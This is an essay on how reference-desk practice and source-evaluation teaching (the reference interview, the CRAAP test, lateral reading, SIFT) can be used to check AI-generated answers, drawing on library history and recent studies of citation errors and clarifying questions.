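# What reference librarianship and the teaching of source evaluation offer for checking AI answers

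## Two library traditions and the errors in AI answers

In reference work, a librarian takes a question from someone at a desk or in a chat window, finds the answer in a source, and shows where it came from. Information literacy is the ability to find, judge and use information. Librarians do much of the teaching of it, mostly in schools and universities. The two jobs overlap, and the same person often does both.

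Both traditions apply to AI answers, the texts that a language model produces in reply to questions. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of writing to predict the next word. People mostly ask about things they do not already know, so they are badly placed to judge the reply. Librarians know this problem well because they answer questions in fields they never studied and teach students who have to decide whether to believe a text on a subject that is new to them.

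### From the reference desk to AI guides

Samuel Green, a public librarian, made the first explicit proposal for personal help to readers in 1876, according to *Reference service*, a short history in *College & Research Libraries News*. Some librarians objected that they would get many frivolous questions, and others thought their time was better spent on catalogues and book lists that readers could use themselves. Melvil Dewey disagreed, and at Columbia College in the 1880s he set up a reference department with staff assigned to help readers. By 1891 the work was known as "reference work", and by the early 1900s large American libraries had a reference desk. The librarians at these desks became known for their close knowledge of reference books, but some writers of the time thought the main skill was knowing from long experience what an inquirer actually wanted. In the 1960s and 1970s a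 literature developed on this skill under the name "reference interview", meaning the conversation in which a librarian finds out what a person needs to know before searching for it.

The reference librarian's job has changed less than its tools. Tyckoson (2003), in *On the desirableness of personal relations between librarians and readers*, argued that the functions Green gave the reference librarian remain the core of the service. The Reference and User Services Association (RUSA), an American professional body, defines reference as "providing assistance by using expertise in response to an information need" in its *Definitions of Reference* (2021). RUSA also distinguishes reference, which starts from a need that somebody has now, from formal instruction, which an instructor initiates to prepare students for needs they will have later.

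Librarians were teaching long before they had a reference desk, if one counts the Harvard College librarian who occasionally lectured on the library's rare books in the 1820s. Paul Zurkowski, the president of an information-industry association, coined the term "information literacy" in 1974. Secker's *Information Literacy at 50* recounts that he thought there was already more information than people could evaluate, and that he hoped a public campaign would retrain the population by 1984. *Information literacy* summarises a 1989 report in which a committee of the American Library Association described an information-literate person as one who can tell when they need information and can locate, evaluate and use it effectively. The Association of College and Research Libraries (ACRL) adopted that wording almost unchanged in its *Information Literacy Competency Standards for Higher Education*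 (2000). *Perspectives on the Framework* (2026) recounts how revisions of the Standards led to the ACRL Framework of 2016, a statement of core concepts. Sharpe (2026), in *Virtual Vote*, called a board vote on a new version in August 2026.

"Evaluate" is the hard word in that definition, and librarians interpreted it using criteria they already had. *A Short History of CRAAP* (2018), a post on the blog Hapgood by Mike Caulfield, who devised a rival method, traces these criteria to 1978. That year a library network asked health professionals how they assessed health information, so that its librarians could choose materials better. The criteria included accuracy, currency, point of view and scope of coverage. Coverage was prominent in the old lists because libraries had limited budgets. When the web came, librarians building collections of websites used their criteria for printed reference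 books, as a collection named CyberStacks said it did in 1995. By 1996 Marsha Tate and Jan Alexander had turned five of the traditional criteria into a lesson plan for students. Sarah Blakeslee, of California State University, doubted that anyone could remember such lists, so she replaced a few terms with synonyms to make an acronym. *The CRAAP Test* (2004) has 27 questions grouped under five criteria: currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose.

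Caulfield complains that a method for deciding what to buy came to be used for deciding what to believe. The criteria are sensible, but a librarian choosing an encyclopedia has training and time that a student looking at a web page usually lacks. The main alternative is lateral reading, which means leaving a text to see what other sources say about its origin and claims. Caulfield's SIFT (stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, trace claims to their original context) turns lateral reading into a routine.

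Libraries have most recently added guides to AI, and university libraries now run courses that teach students to assess AI text. Library staff need these skills too, and ACRL adopted a set of AI competencies for them on October 3, 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *ACRL Board of Directors Approves New AI Competencies for Academic Library Workers*).

### Three kinds of AI answer

How much a reader can check depends on how the model came by its answer.

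A model can answer from its training alone, composing the reply from learned patterns without looking anything up. The reader then has no record of where any of the text came from. The model composes any references in the same way, so the only way to test them is to look for the works.

A search-assisted answer is one that the model writes after searching the web, and it usually includes links. In ChatGPT, a reader can open each citation and often a panel that lists the cited pages and other relevant links. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warns in *Searching the web with ChatGPT* that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises people to open the cited source and check whether it supports the answer.

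OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for software developers, explains that the citations in an answer's text cover only the most relevant references, and that the full list of pages the model consulted is often longer. Developers can also retrieve a log of the searches the model ran and, for some models, the pages it opened. The log matters because a model can write an answer from search snippets, the few lines of preview that come with each result, and cite a page it never opened. Readers can't tell from the link whether the model opened the page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) studies this problem.

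A deep research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. In ChatGPT this may take 5 to 30 minutes, and OpenAI's *Research with ChatGPT* (2026) recommends it for open-ended questions and ordinary search for single facts. Deep research gives the user far more to inspect than ordinary search does. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user can edit a research plan before the work begins, follow and interrupt the work, and afterwards review a list of the sources used and a history of the agent's activity.

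A long record can still have gaps. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that could not find something a report's structure called for and filled the gap from their training. Such a report mixes training-only passages with cited ones, and a reader may have no way to tell which are which. A missing citation is not enough to identify a training-only passage, since a sentence can lack one for other reasons. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), which labels the sentences of deep research reports, has one label for sentences that need no citation and another for sentences whose underlying material had citations that were lost before the final text.

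### Six errors to catch

The simplest failure is a false statement with no source attached. The others need names, because different checks catch them.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | An answer cites a journal article, complete with authors and page numbers, that nobody ever wrote. |
| Real reference that does not support the claim | An answer gives a dose for children and links to a page about adults. |
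| Accurate report of a poor source | An answer to a medical question faithfully repeats a personal wellness blog. |
| Outdated fact | An answer names a chief executive who left five months ago. |
| Omission | An answer lists the benefits of a drug and leaves out its dangerous interaction with a common medicine. |
| Right answer to the wrong question | A tenant in Scotland asks how much notice a landlord must give and gets the correct rule for England. |

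A fabricated reference should be the easiest error to establish, since the work either exists or does not, but a dead link alone does not prove fabrication. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates fabricated links, which never led anywhere, from stale ones, whose pages once existed but are now gone. Fabricated links also occur in search-assisted answers and deep research reports, so web access does not rule them out. Fabricated references also spread beyond AI answers. In *AI, libraries, and literacy*, an editorial in a medical librarians' journal, Carroll, Boruff and Kraft (2026) describe citations to non-existent papers as common in published research.

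When a real reference does not support the claim, the error is easy to miss at a glance because the link opens and the page is about the right subject. The distortion can also be slight. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where the source contains the claim but the answer drops a crucial qualifier or reverses the claim's direction.

They treat the choice of source as a separate matter, which seems right, because an answer can represent a page perfectly even when the page is the wrong one to rely on. A personal blog may be good enough for a cooking question but not for a medical one, and a page written to promote a product is a poor source for a factual question even where its facts are correct. Carroll and colleagues mention a worse kind of poor source, in which somebody deliberately invented diseases and placed them in training data, and these are now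 cited as real conditions.

An AI answer can pass several checks and still be wrong. Walters and colleagues asked a widely available model, in a prompt dated August 8, 2026, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered that he was, with a link to paypal.com. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. The link led to an old article on PayPal's own site, which is among the most authoritative sources on who runs the company. A reader who checked that the reference existed, supported the claim and came from a good publisher would have caught the error only by also checking the article's date.

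An omission is even harder to notice, because every sentence and link in the answer can be correct. Readers can tell that something is missing only if they have seen another account of the subject.

The problem of a right answer to the wrong question is probably more common than it looks. In *Look before you leap*, Caulfield argues that people who complain of unreliable search results usually have a relevance problem, meaning that the page would suit someone else. His example is a person who searches for vitamin K and eczema to find out what medical associations advise and ends up, without noticing, on a site that sells supplements. He thinks AI search has made such mismatches much less common, because people can now ask a full question and refine the kind of source they want before they click on anything.

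Models can also change the question before they search. ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more queries that it sends to outside search providers. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher's question about the latest cancer drugs that target CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". What ChatGPT remembers about the user may also affect the query. This presumably helps in most cases, but when the rewrite is wrong, the model may answer the rewritten question correctly but not the one the user asked. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* lists queries that are too broad, or that miss the information need, among the errors of search agents.

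### The missing author

Source evaluation, as librarians have taught it, begins by asking who wrote a text and why. The CRAAP test asks these questions under "authority" and "purpose", and the "investigate the source" step in SIFT is a quicker way to answer them. They help little with an AI answer. The University of Maryland's *Assess Content*, part of a course from around 2024, teaches students that they cannot check AI text by the credibility of its source or author, as they usually would.

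An AI answer does have a company behind it, and it is useful to know that company's interests and how often testers find its model right. But the company's name is the same on every answer, and a success rate does not show which answers are wrong. Most readers of a printed encyclopedia have never heard of the person who wrote a given entry either, but they can rely on the editors who approved that text and on thousands of other readers who see the same words and may complain about them. A model writes each answer once, usually for one person, so these checks are usually missing.

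Other checklist questions fail in the opposite way, because the answer passes them too easily. The text counts as current because the model has just written it, even if the facts in it are old. It counts as relevant because the model wrote it to fit the question. The spelling is fine, and there may well be references.

So the reader has to check the answer's claims and cited sources rather than judge the text as a whole. Search-assisted answers and deep research reports cite pages that have publishers, so the reader can ask who is responsible for those pages. An answer from training alone cites no such pages, and the reader has to find sources for its claims. The Maryland course recommends lateral reading for this, which means leaving the AI output and checking the claims in other sources.

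From 2022 until late 2024, Caulfield recalls in *SIFT for AI*, he told everyone who asked for an AI version of SIFT that SIFT was enough. *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal* explains the version he now proposes, in which source verification remains central but comes later, and a step named "investigate the evidence" moves up. In his classes, students ask the model to set out the evidence for a claim, the rebuttals, and how strong the evidence is, and they also trace claims to sources outside the model. Unlike the Maryland students, who leave the AI answer in order to check it, Caulfield's students use the tool that may have made the mistake to help them look for it.

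Carroll and colleagues are stricter than either. They argue that researchers should use AI only for tasks they already know how to do, because otherwise they cannot be confident that the output is valid. That rule is reasonable for someone writing a paper, but it nearly defeats the purpose for someone with a question, since people ask about what they do not know, and reference desks exist for that reason.

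The librarians' practices that people can use when they check an AI answer themselves may differ from those that developers can build into the models, or into tools that check the models' answers. A program can easily open every page that a long report cites, which is tedious for a person. A librarian can work out what somebody really wants to know in a few minutes of conversation, and ChatGPT's deep research attempts something similar when it asks clarifying questions before it starts.

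## Settling the question, answering from a source and referring on

A reference librarian following good practice first asks an open question and talks with the person until she knows what they need. Then she searches, gives an answer along with the name of its source, and asks whether it settled the question. If she cannot find an answer, she refers the person to someone who might have one. An AI usually skips the opening conversation and either starts with a search or answers without one.

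### What people ask and what they need

Librarians have this conversation because the first question is often a poor guide to the need. Robert Taylor, a library director, gave the standard account of the problem in 1968. Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, drew on long taped interviews with librarians and information specialists, and described four levels of a question:

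- The visceral need is the actual need before the person can express it, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction.
- The conscious need is a description in the person's head, which would come out as a rambling statement.
- The formalized need is a clear statement of what the person wants to know.
- The compromised need is the question as the person puts it to the library, recast to fit what they think the library can deliver.

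The librarian hears the compromised version and tries to work back to the formalized need, or even the conscious one, before searching. One person in Taylor's interviews wanted to verify that a place called P existed, and the request turned into a search for information on rat repellents. Another asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* but needed material for a company proposal on commercial aviation. Taylor thought people ask such narrow questions as if they were ashamed to show their ignorance.

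He also listed five things the librarian has to find out: the subject, the reason for asking, the person's background, how the question fits the way the library organises its material, and what kind of answer the person will accept. He thought the reason was probably the most important, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it.

Asking "Why do you want this information?" can backfire, though. *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview* uses theory from linguistics and philosophy to explain why such an ambiguous question may get an unproductive or even hostile reply. It suggests neutral questioning as one remedy, a technique that Dervin and Dewdney (1986) set out in *Neutral questioning*. They treat searching for information as trying to make sense of something. According to Lin (2010), in *Neutral Questioning*, the librarian asks what situation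 gave rise to the question, what gap there is in the person's knowledge, and how they will use the answer. The questions are open, so people reply in their own words, but the librarian still guides the conversation. Radford and Connaway (2007), in *Are We Getting Warmer?*, give an example from a library chat: "How are you hoping to use this information?"

It is less clear that the open form itself matters. Pellegrino, in *Reference Interview Strategies in Virtual ("Chat") Reference*, found no correlation between open questions and the success of the interview. Service in her chats was generally good, so there may have been little difference to explain.

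### Naming the source and following up

Librarians name their sources because they answer questions on subjects in which they are not experts, such as tax and medicine. The answer has to be based on a publication that the person asking can inspect.

This leaves the judging to the person who asked, who may not do it. One of Taylor's interviewees described giving chemists and engineers papers that reported different values for the same property. The library's staff had no time to weigh the papers, and management hoped the scientists would. The interviewee estimated that about 1% did. Some of the others took the first value in the pile or averaged all the values.

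The follow-up question comes next. The 1996 version of RUSA's guidelines made the librarian responsible for finding out whether the person was satisfied. A 2022 draft of the latest revision has sections on inclusion, approachability, interest, listening and inquiring, searching, and closure and follow-up. The current version, *Guidelines for Behavioral Performance of Reference and Information Service Providers 2023* (2023), covers anyone in a library who answers informational questions or conducts reference interviews.

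Librarians cannot judge well by impression whether they have helped someone. In *Voices from the Other Side*, Bidwell (2007) retells a case in which a librarian showed a student how to search a psychology database and thought it had gone fine because the student "seemed capable". The student came away believing the librarian had not wanted to help.

### How often librarians skip the interview

The Library Visit Study, a long-running Canadian project, sent library students to reference desks with questions that mattered to them. Nilsen (2004), in *The Library Visit Study*, compares 261 visits to physical desks, made between 1991 and 2000, with 40 answered enquiries by chat or email in 2003. Staff conducted a reference interview in 49% of the desk visits and 20% of the online enquiries. A single question about what the student needed counted as an interview, even a closed one such as "Are you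 writing a paper on this topic?" None of the email exchanges included a question about the student's need.

Follow-up was even rarer at the desk. Nilsen writes that staff asked a follow-up question in 36% of desk visits and 30% of online enquiries, but her table labels the same figures "lack of follow-up". In 37% of desk visits, staff pointed the student to a source and never checked whether it helped, which the researchers call an unmonitored referral.

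The harm is clearest in single cases. One student who wanted to know about jet lag came away with books on flying a light aircraft. Of the students at physical desks, 65% said they would return to the same member of staff. Those who would not usually cited a skipped interview, an unmonitored referral or no follow-up. Nilsen does not compare return rates with and without an interview, so the study cannot measure the effect of skipping one. Library students may also be harder to please than the public.

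Bidwell describes a larger study from 2002, in which Saxton and Richardson examined more than 3,500 genuine enquiries in California. They found that librarians who followed RUSA's guidelines helped people find what they needed. The librarians knew about the study and reported their own enquiries, which probably made the results too favourable.

### A question about bleeding

Suppose a nurse on a surgical ward asks about the advantages and risks of nebulized tranexamic acid for managing bleeding. The drug helps blood clots last, and "nebulized" means that the patient breathes it in as a mist. The nurse's patient has just had their tonsils out, but the nurse doesn't mention this. The question still looks complete because it names a drug, a method and a purpose.

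Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, gave both versions of this question to DR Tulu, an openly available deep research agent. When the question mentioned tonsils, the report covered bleeding after tonsil surgery, including the care of children and when to operate again. When it didn't, the report mainly covered patients who cough up blood from their lungs, with some discussion of nosebleeds. The first report scored 0.83 and the second 0.42 on a list of points that a good answer to the full question should cover.

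A librarian using neutral questioning would ask the nurse what was happening on the ward, and the nurse would immediately mention the tonsils. The librarian might then ask what the nurse had to decide, and learn that it was whether to give the drug while waiting for a surgeon. An agent that answers without asking reports that the inhaled drug stops bleeding within 30 minutes more often than the injected one. That may well be right for emergency patients with bleeding lungs. The nurse could open the cited source, find that it supports the claim, and still apply the claim to the wrong kind of patient.

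Wen and colleagues tested three agents on three sets of questions. When they removed every important detail from the questions, the quality of the answers fell by 26% to 65%, but the cited documents supported the claims about as often as before. To learn what people leave out, they had first studied three junior researchers who used DR Tulu for two weeks. In 176 of 203 cases where a researcher rewrote a question, the final version added information, most often about scope, such as the place, period or population.

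### How often models ask

The agents rarely asked about missing details. When every important detail was missing, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the question set, and the other two agents did so in at most 2%. More often, the agents answered as if the question were complete. Their searches then relied less on the user's words and, apparently, more on what the models had learned in training. The study left out closed commercial systems, so it does not cover ChatGPT's deep research, which can ask questions before it starts.

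Ordinary question answering shows a similar gap. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. An ambiguous question might be "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions to answer, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. They asked even less often when the prompt included passages from Wikipedia, which is a bad sign for search-assisted answers.

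"Knowing" may overstate what the models did, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labels nearly every question ambiguous will catch most of the ones that are. The prompt also told the models to answer directly, which would discourage them from asking questions. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, are now well out of date.

Su and Cardie blame training, because a model learns to give an immediate answer if the people who rate its replies prefer one. Researchers have tried to change what training rewards. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method that simulates the rest of the conversation with an artificial user and scores each possible clarifying question by the accuracy of the answer it leads to. The model is trained to prefer the questions that score well, so it learns to ask only when a question improves the answer. *CLAIM* (2026)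 uses a measure of the model's uncertainty to guide clarification. Even so, *Let Me Clarify* reports that models seldom ask in practice.

There is less evidence on how much asking improves accuracy. *Let Me Clarify* cites earlier work in which a single well-chosen question improved search results. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) found only a correlation between better clarifying questions and better final reports. The losses that Wen and colleagues measured put a rough ceiling on the improvement, since even a perfect interview could only recover the missing details.

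### What clarifying questions do to the user

People like being asked clarifying questions, but they check the answers less afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For instance, one plan allowed the user to install the lock themselves, as they wanted, but the lock would arrive in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

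Those who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, and few found the questions a burden. But they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%. People accepted 60% of the recommendations with an error in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with an error elsewhere.

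This does not make clarifying questions harmful overall. The researchers planted the same number of errors for both groups, whereas in real use good questions should prevent some. People who had answered questions also accepted more of the correct recommendations. But the librarian's last step matters more when a model conducts an interview, because the interview itself makes the user less wary.

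Few people seem to mind waiting for an AI's answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), 45% of participants' comments on waiting described little or no effect, and 31% took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating. Only 7% mentioned impatience, frustration or lost focus. But what people do may differ from what they report. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on a site where visitors compare models, and found that slower first answers led to fewer follow-up questions. This matters if people use a second question to correct a misunderstanding. Both studies concern slow replies, and people may feel differently about time spent answering a useful question.

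### Why not just rephrase?

Most people who type a question want an answer and can type again if they get the wrong one, so a model that keeps asking what they mean would be tiresome. Research on human conversation gives this objection some support. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people do not commonly ask for clarification when language is ambiguous, and that most of the ambiguity appeared to be deliberate, for efficiency. Missing details also do not always matter. When Wen and colleagues replaced "sodium hydroxide" and "zeolite" with vaguer words in a question about purifying biogas, DR Tulu still identified the materials and scored higher than with the original wording.

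Rephrasing is easy when the mistake is obvious. Someone who wanted the 1982 film *Annie* and gets the 2014 one will notice and add the year. The nurse might not notice, because the report has the right drug, the right method and sound citations. People can only rephrase if they notice that the answer missed, which is less likely the less they know about the subject. The junior researchers did rewrite their questions, but they were working on their own research, and Wen and colleagues had told them to check every response carefully and try again until they were satisfied. Rephrasing also takes more time and effort with deep research, since the user has to read a long report, work out what went wrong and wait for another one.

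A model could also answer at once and state its assumption. In Wen and colleagues' tests, answers with a stated assumption usually lost more quality than those where the agent noticed nothing. That may only mean that agents notice a gap when it is large. The scores also don't measure the main benefit: a reader who sees the assumption can correct it. Stating the assumption seems the best compromise for a quick chat. A research run can take up to half an hour, so asking one or two questions first adds little time.

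### What carries over

Naming the source is the practice that carries over most easily to AI answers, and search-assisted answers already include sources. The weakness Taylor's interviewee saw in the chemists carries over too. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, each paragraph of the recommendations had a button that showed its sources, but people who got no clarifying questions used at least one of these buttons in only 46% of cases.

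A follow-up question is also easy to add, but it has to ask for a reply. Nilsen did not count the recorded messages that closed many library chats as follow-up questions, and she noted that "Hope this helps!" hardly encourages users to say when it didn't. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask the user to compare a proposed schedule with their requirements. A model can focus such a question on the parts it asked about earlier, where people are most likely to miss an error.

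The negotiation is much harder to copy. A model can produce open questions, but Taylor's librarians also had what one of them called "eternal suspicion" that the request was not the real need, and they often knew the person asking. They knew who was thorough, who was in a hurry, and who was relaying a question for a vice president and could not explain the reason for it. A chatbot's memory of a user may supply some of this knowledge. One librarian also complained that a written question gives no feedback, and a chatbot usually receives only writing.

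### Declining and referring on

A librarian who cannot answer a question refers the person elsewhere. A model's closest equivalent is declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests this on 20 sets of questions, including some that lack necessary information, rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The sets also contain answerable questions, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything. Even the best models of the time struggled, and larger ones did no better. Training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at declining. A carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, helped somewhat.

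Later work has tried to fix this through training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models can detect that a question has no answer and still fail to decline. Its two-stage method made them better at declining without harming their reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that rewards for efficient reasoning also made models better at declining when a task lacked information. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to write "I don't know" in a fixed form that a program can detect by exact match.

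A good referral takes more than naming someone else to ask. The librarians Taylor interviewed remembered who knew what, and before referring anyone they asked whom the person had already talked to and whether the librarian should make the contact. Libraries often fail at this too. When Benson, Butler and colleagues studied the reference service at Brigham Young University, they found that the desk assistants felt isolated from the subject specialists and that the system for referring people to those specialists worked poorly. A model can easily suggest a pharmacist or a tenants' advice service, but to match a good referral it would also have to identify one that is open, takes this kind of question and has not already turned the person away.

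## Leaving the text to check it: checklists, lateral reading and SIFT

Even when an AI has understood the question and replied with links, the reader still has to decide whether to believe the reply. Teachers of information literacy have two main methods for this: checklists such as the CRAAP test, which students mostly answer by looking at the text itself, and lateral reading, in which they leave the text almost at once to check it elsewhere.

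### The CRAAP test in use

The CRAAP test has been a staple of library teaching since 2004. Chico State's *CRAAP Test Separates Good Resources from Bad*, from the university where Blakeslee devised it, illustrates the five criteria with claims about COVID-19:

- Currency: is the information recent enough? American regulators authorised hydroxychloroquine for emergency use early in the pandemic and later withdrew the authorisation, so a page that recommends it may simply be old.
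- Relevance: does it answer the question? The total number of cases in a county does not show whether the spread is slowing.
- Authority: who is behind it? A Michigan doctor's viral video showed people how to disinfect their groceries, and several health organisations quickly rejected the advice.
- Accuracy: are the facts right and in context? It was true that 94% of American COVID-19 deaths involved other conditions, but these included pneumonia, which the virus often causes.
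- Purpose: why does it exist? A company that sells zinc supplements is a poor source on whether zinc helps.

The CRAAP test suits the way librarians have to teach. A professor often invites a librarian for a single session, and *Have a CCOW* (Tardiff, 2022) points out that good habits are hard to teach in 50 minutes. The test's five criteria are easy to remember because their initials spell its name, and students can apply them to books as well as websites.

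Early evidence suggested that lists like this did not work. On Hapgood, Caulfield recounts a 1998 study in which Ann Scholz-Crane asked students to evaluate two flawed websites. She gave only some of them the usual criteria, and told them all that they could use the whole web. Only 7 of 25 recognised that the author of a press release was the organisation whose site it was on. The others took the author to be the contact person named at the bottom. Scholz-Crane found no sign that any student had looked outside the document to identify its author, while all four librarians who did the same task consulted other pages. The students without the list also used much the same criteria as those who had it, which may be the most damaging result because it suggests that the list taught students little they weren't already doing.

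### How fact-checkers read

The main evidence for lateral reading comes from *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017), a study of how ten history professors, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students evaluated live websites. The researchers chose historians because judging sources is a large part of their job. Everyone thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers reminded them before each task that they could open new tabs and go anywhere on the web.

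In the first task, participants compared articles about bullying on two websites, with up to five minutes for each site. One article came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article looked scientific, with an abstract and references, and it advised schools not to single out any group of pupils as at special risk.

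Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians equivocated, while 60% of the students chose the College and 20% chose the Academy. *Preparing College Students for a Digital Age* (Ziv and Bene, 2022) gives slightly different figures for the same study, with 64% of students preferring the College and 40% of historians equivocating.

In the second task, participants had five minutes to evaluate an article on minimumwage.com. The article argued that if the United States raised wages as Denmark had, food prices would rise and jobs would decline. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a nonprofit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both the site and the institute. Participants who had not reached the institute's site after five minutes got three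 more minutes and a hint that someone else had paid for minimumwage.com.

In the third task, participants had five minutes to search for who had paid the legal fees when nine school students sued California over job protection for teachers. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

| Measure | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time before leaving the College's page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
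| Average time to find the institute behind minimumwage.com | 51 s | 3 min 40 s | 5 min 18 s |
| Share who traced the site to the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to name the lawsuit's backer | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
| Quality of the answer about the backer, out of 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The times for leaving the College's page cover only those who left. Two historians and nine students never did.

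The fact-checkers were faster because they read less. One of them looked at the minimum wage article for six seconds before opening the "About" page, which led her to the institute. She found the institute's description of itself "profoundly not helpful" and searched for its name. She passed over the first four results and opened the website SourceWatch, where she read that a public relations firm had created the institute. Then she followed SourceWatch's citation to a radio story and searched the text for the institute's name to confirm the claim. A New York Times reporter had visited the address and seen no sign of an institute there. She did all this in a little over two minutes before going back to the article.

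Most of the historians read the pages closely, as they would a document in an archive, and this misled them. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references under the College's article and generally took them as a reason to trust it, though the ten references included two Yahoo News blogs and an online dictionary. Students liked the headings and bullet points, and one was reassured by the lack of advertisements. A search-assisted AI answer has all of these features.

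Leaving the page helps only if the search is good. One historian tried to check minimumwage.com but typed its name as separate words, without quotation marks, and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to reading the site.

The fact-checkers were the slowest to find the lawsuit's backer. They read the list of results before clicking on anything and then confirmed the name in another source. The students mostly took the name from wherever they found it, sometimes a site run by one side in the dispute.

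The study's groups were small, and two of the three tasks used a site that looked more neutral than it was, the kind of site where leaving the page helps most. The fact-checkers check sources for a living and already knew which publications had good reputations. Two of the historians worked much as the fact-checkers did, so the habit of leaving the page is not limited to one profession, but the study can't show that students who copied it would do equally well. Later trials have tested that by teaching the habit.

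### Lateral reading, step by step

Wineburg and McGrew contrast lateral reading with vertical reading, in which the reader stays on the page and moves up and down it looking for signs of quality. The fact-checkers' approach comes down to six steps:

1. Look at the page just long enough to find the name of the person or organisation behind it.
2. Open a new tab and search for that name in quotation marks. If the results all come from the organisation itself, add words such as "funding" or "who is behind".
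3. Read the list of results before clicking, including the addresses and the lines of preview. Wineburg and McGrew call this click restraint.
4. Open a few results from sources with no tie to the organisation. Wikipedia is often a good start, because its article links to other sources.
5. Confirm anything important in a second source, using the browser's "find" command to avoid reading the whole page.
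6. Return to the original page if it still seems worth reading.

The mechanics are easy to learn, but choosing among the results in the third and fourth steps is harder because the reader must already know something about publishers. A person who has never heard of SourceWatch or the Boston Globe may need to check those sources too.

### The four SIFT moves

Caulfield had been teaching a similar set of habits since 2017, and in 2019 he gave them the acronym SIFT. *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (Caulfield, 2019) explains the reason for each move.

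"Stop" comes first because people start reading, and reacting, before they know what they are looking at. Caulfield suggests stopping again later, when someone has opened a dozen tabs and lost track of the question, to recall how much they need to know. Someone who just wants to repost a story probably only needs to find out whether the publication is reputable, while someone doing serious research may need to verify each claim separately.

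The "Investigate the source" step should take about a minute. Readers should know whether an article on economics is by a Nobel laureate, or whether the dairy industry made a video on the benefits of milk. The laureate may still be wrong and the dairy industry right, but readers will understand the article and the video better if they know who made them.

"Find better coverage" is for readers who care about a claim, not the page where they found it. Caulfield's example is an article from a Save the Koalas Foundation reporting that koalas are extinct. Looking for the best source on koalas, or scanning several to see what most experts think, is quicker than researching the foundation. An earlier version of this move used "other" instead of "better". *Introducing SIFT, a Four Moves Acronym*, also from 2019, explains that the new coverage should ideally improve on the original in at least one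 respect, which depends on the situation.

"Trace claims, quotes and media to the original context" deals with what gets lost in retelling. A video of a fight may begin after the first punch, and an article about a new treatment may cite a paper that found something else. The original is not always the better source, because it is sometimes a paper in a junk journal or an unsupported tweet, which is also worth knowing.

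SIFT is a list too, and Caulfield expected people to ask whether it was just another checklist. He answers that SIFT lists a few things to do, while CRAAP lists many things to consider and rate.

### What a publisher can fake

The main objection to checklists is that many of their questions concern things the publisher controls. Ziv and Bene explain this with signalling theory, which studies how one party uses visible features to influence what another believes. A website's owner gains from looking credible whether or not the site deserves it, and good design, contact details and a list of references are easy to add. Anyone can buy an address ending in ".org", and nearly half of hate groups have one. In one study they describe, 3,446 American high school students evaluated a site that denies human-caused climate change. The fossil fuel industry funds the site, but 96% of the students did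 not find this out. Many gave the ".org" as a reason to trust the site.

Hapgood gives an example that passes all five CRAAP criteria, a well-produced "fact check" of a journalist who had criticised the Russian government. It was days old when Caulfield found it, covered a topic in the news, and had no spelling errors and plenty of references. Its apparent purpose was to check facts. A student could spend 20 minutes on the CRAAP questions and miss the one fact that mattered, which is that the publisher was RT, the Russian state broadcaster.

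Caulfield also thinks that students apply the questions mechanically because 27 are too many. Some questions don't help even a careful student. Tardiff cites an earlier critic, Marc Meola, who noted that students had to say whether a text was free of errors but got no advice on how to find out.

Even so, Ziv and Bene found checklists almost everywhere when they examined the online advice of 50 American universities in 2019 and 2020. 40% of the universities offered only checklists, and 56% mixed checklists with lateral reading without explaining when to use which. Only two universities consistently told students to look outside the page first.

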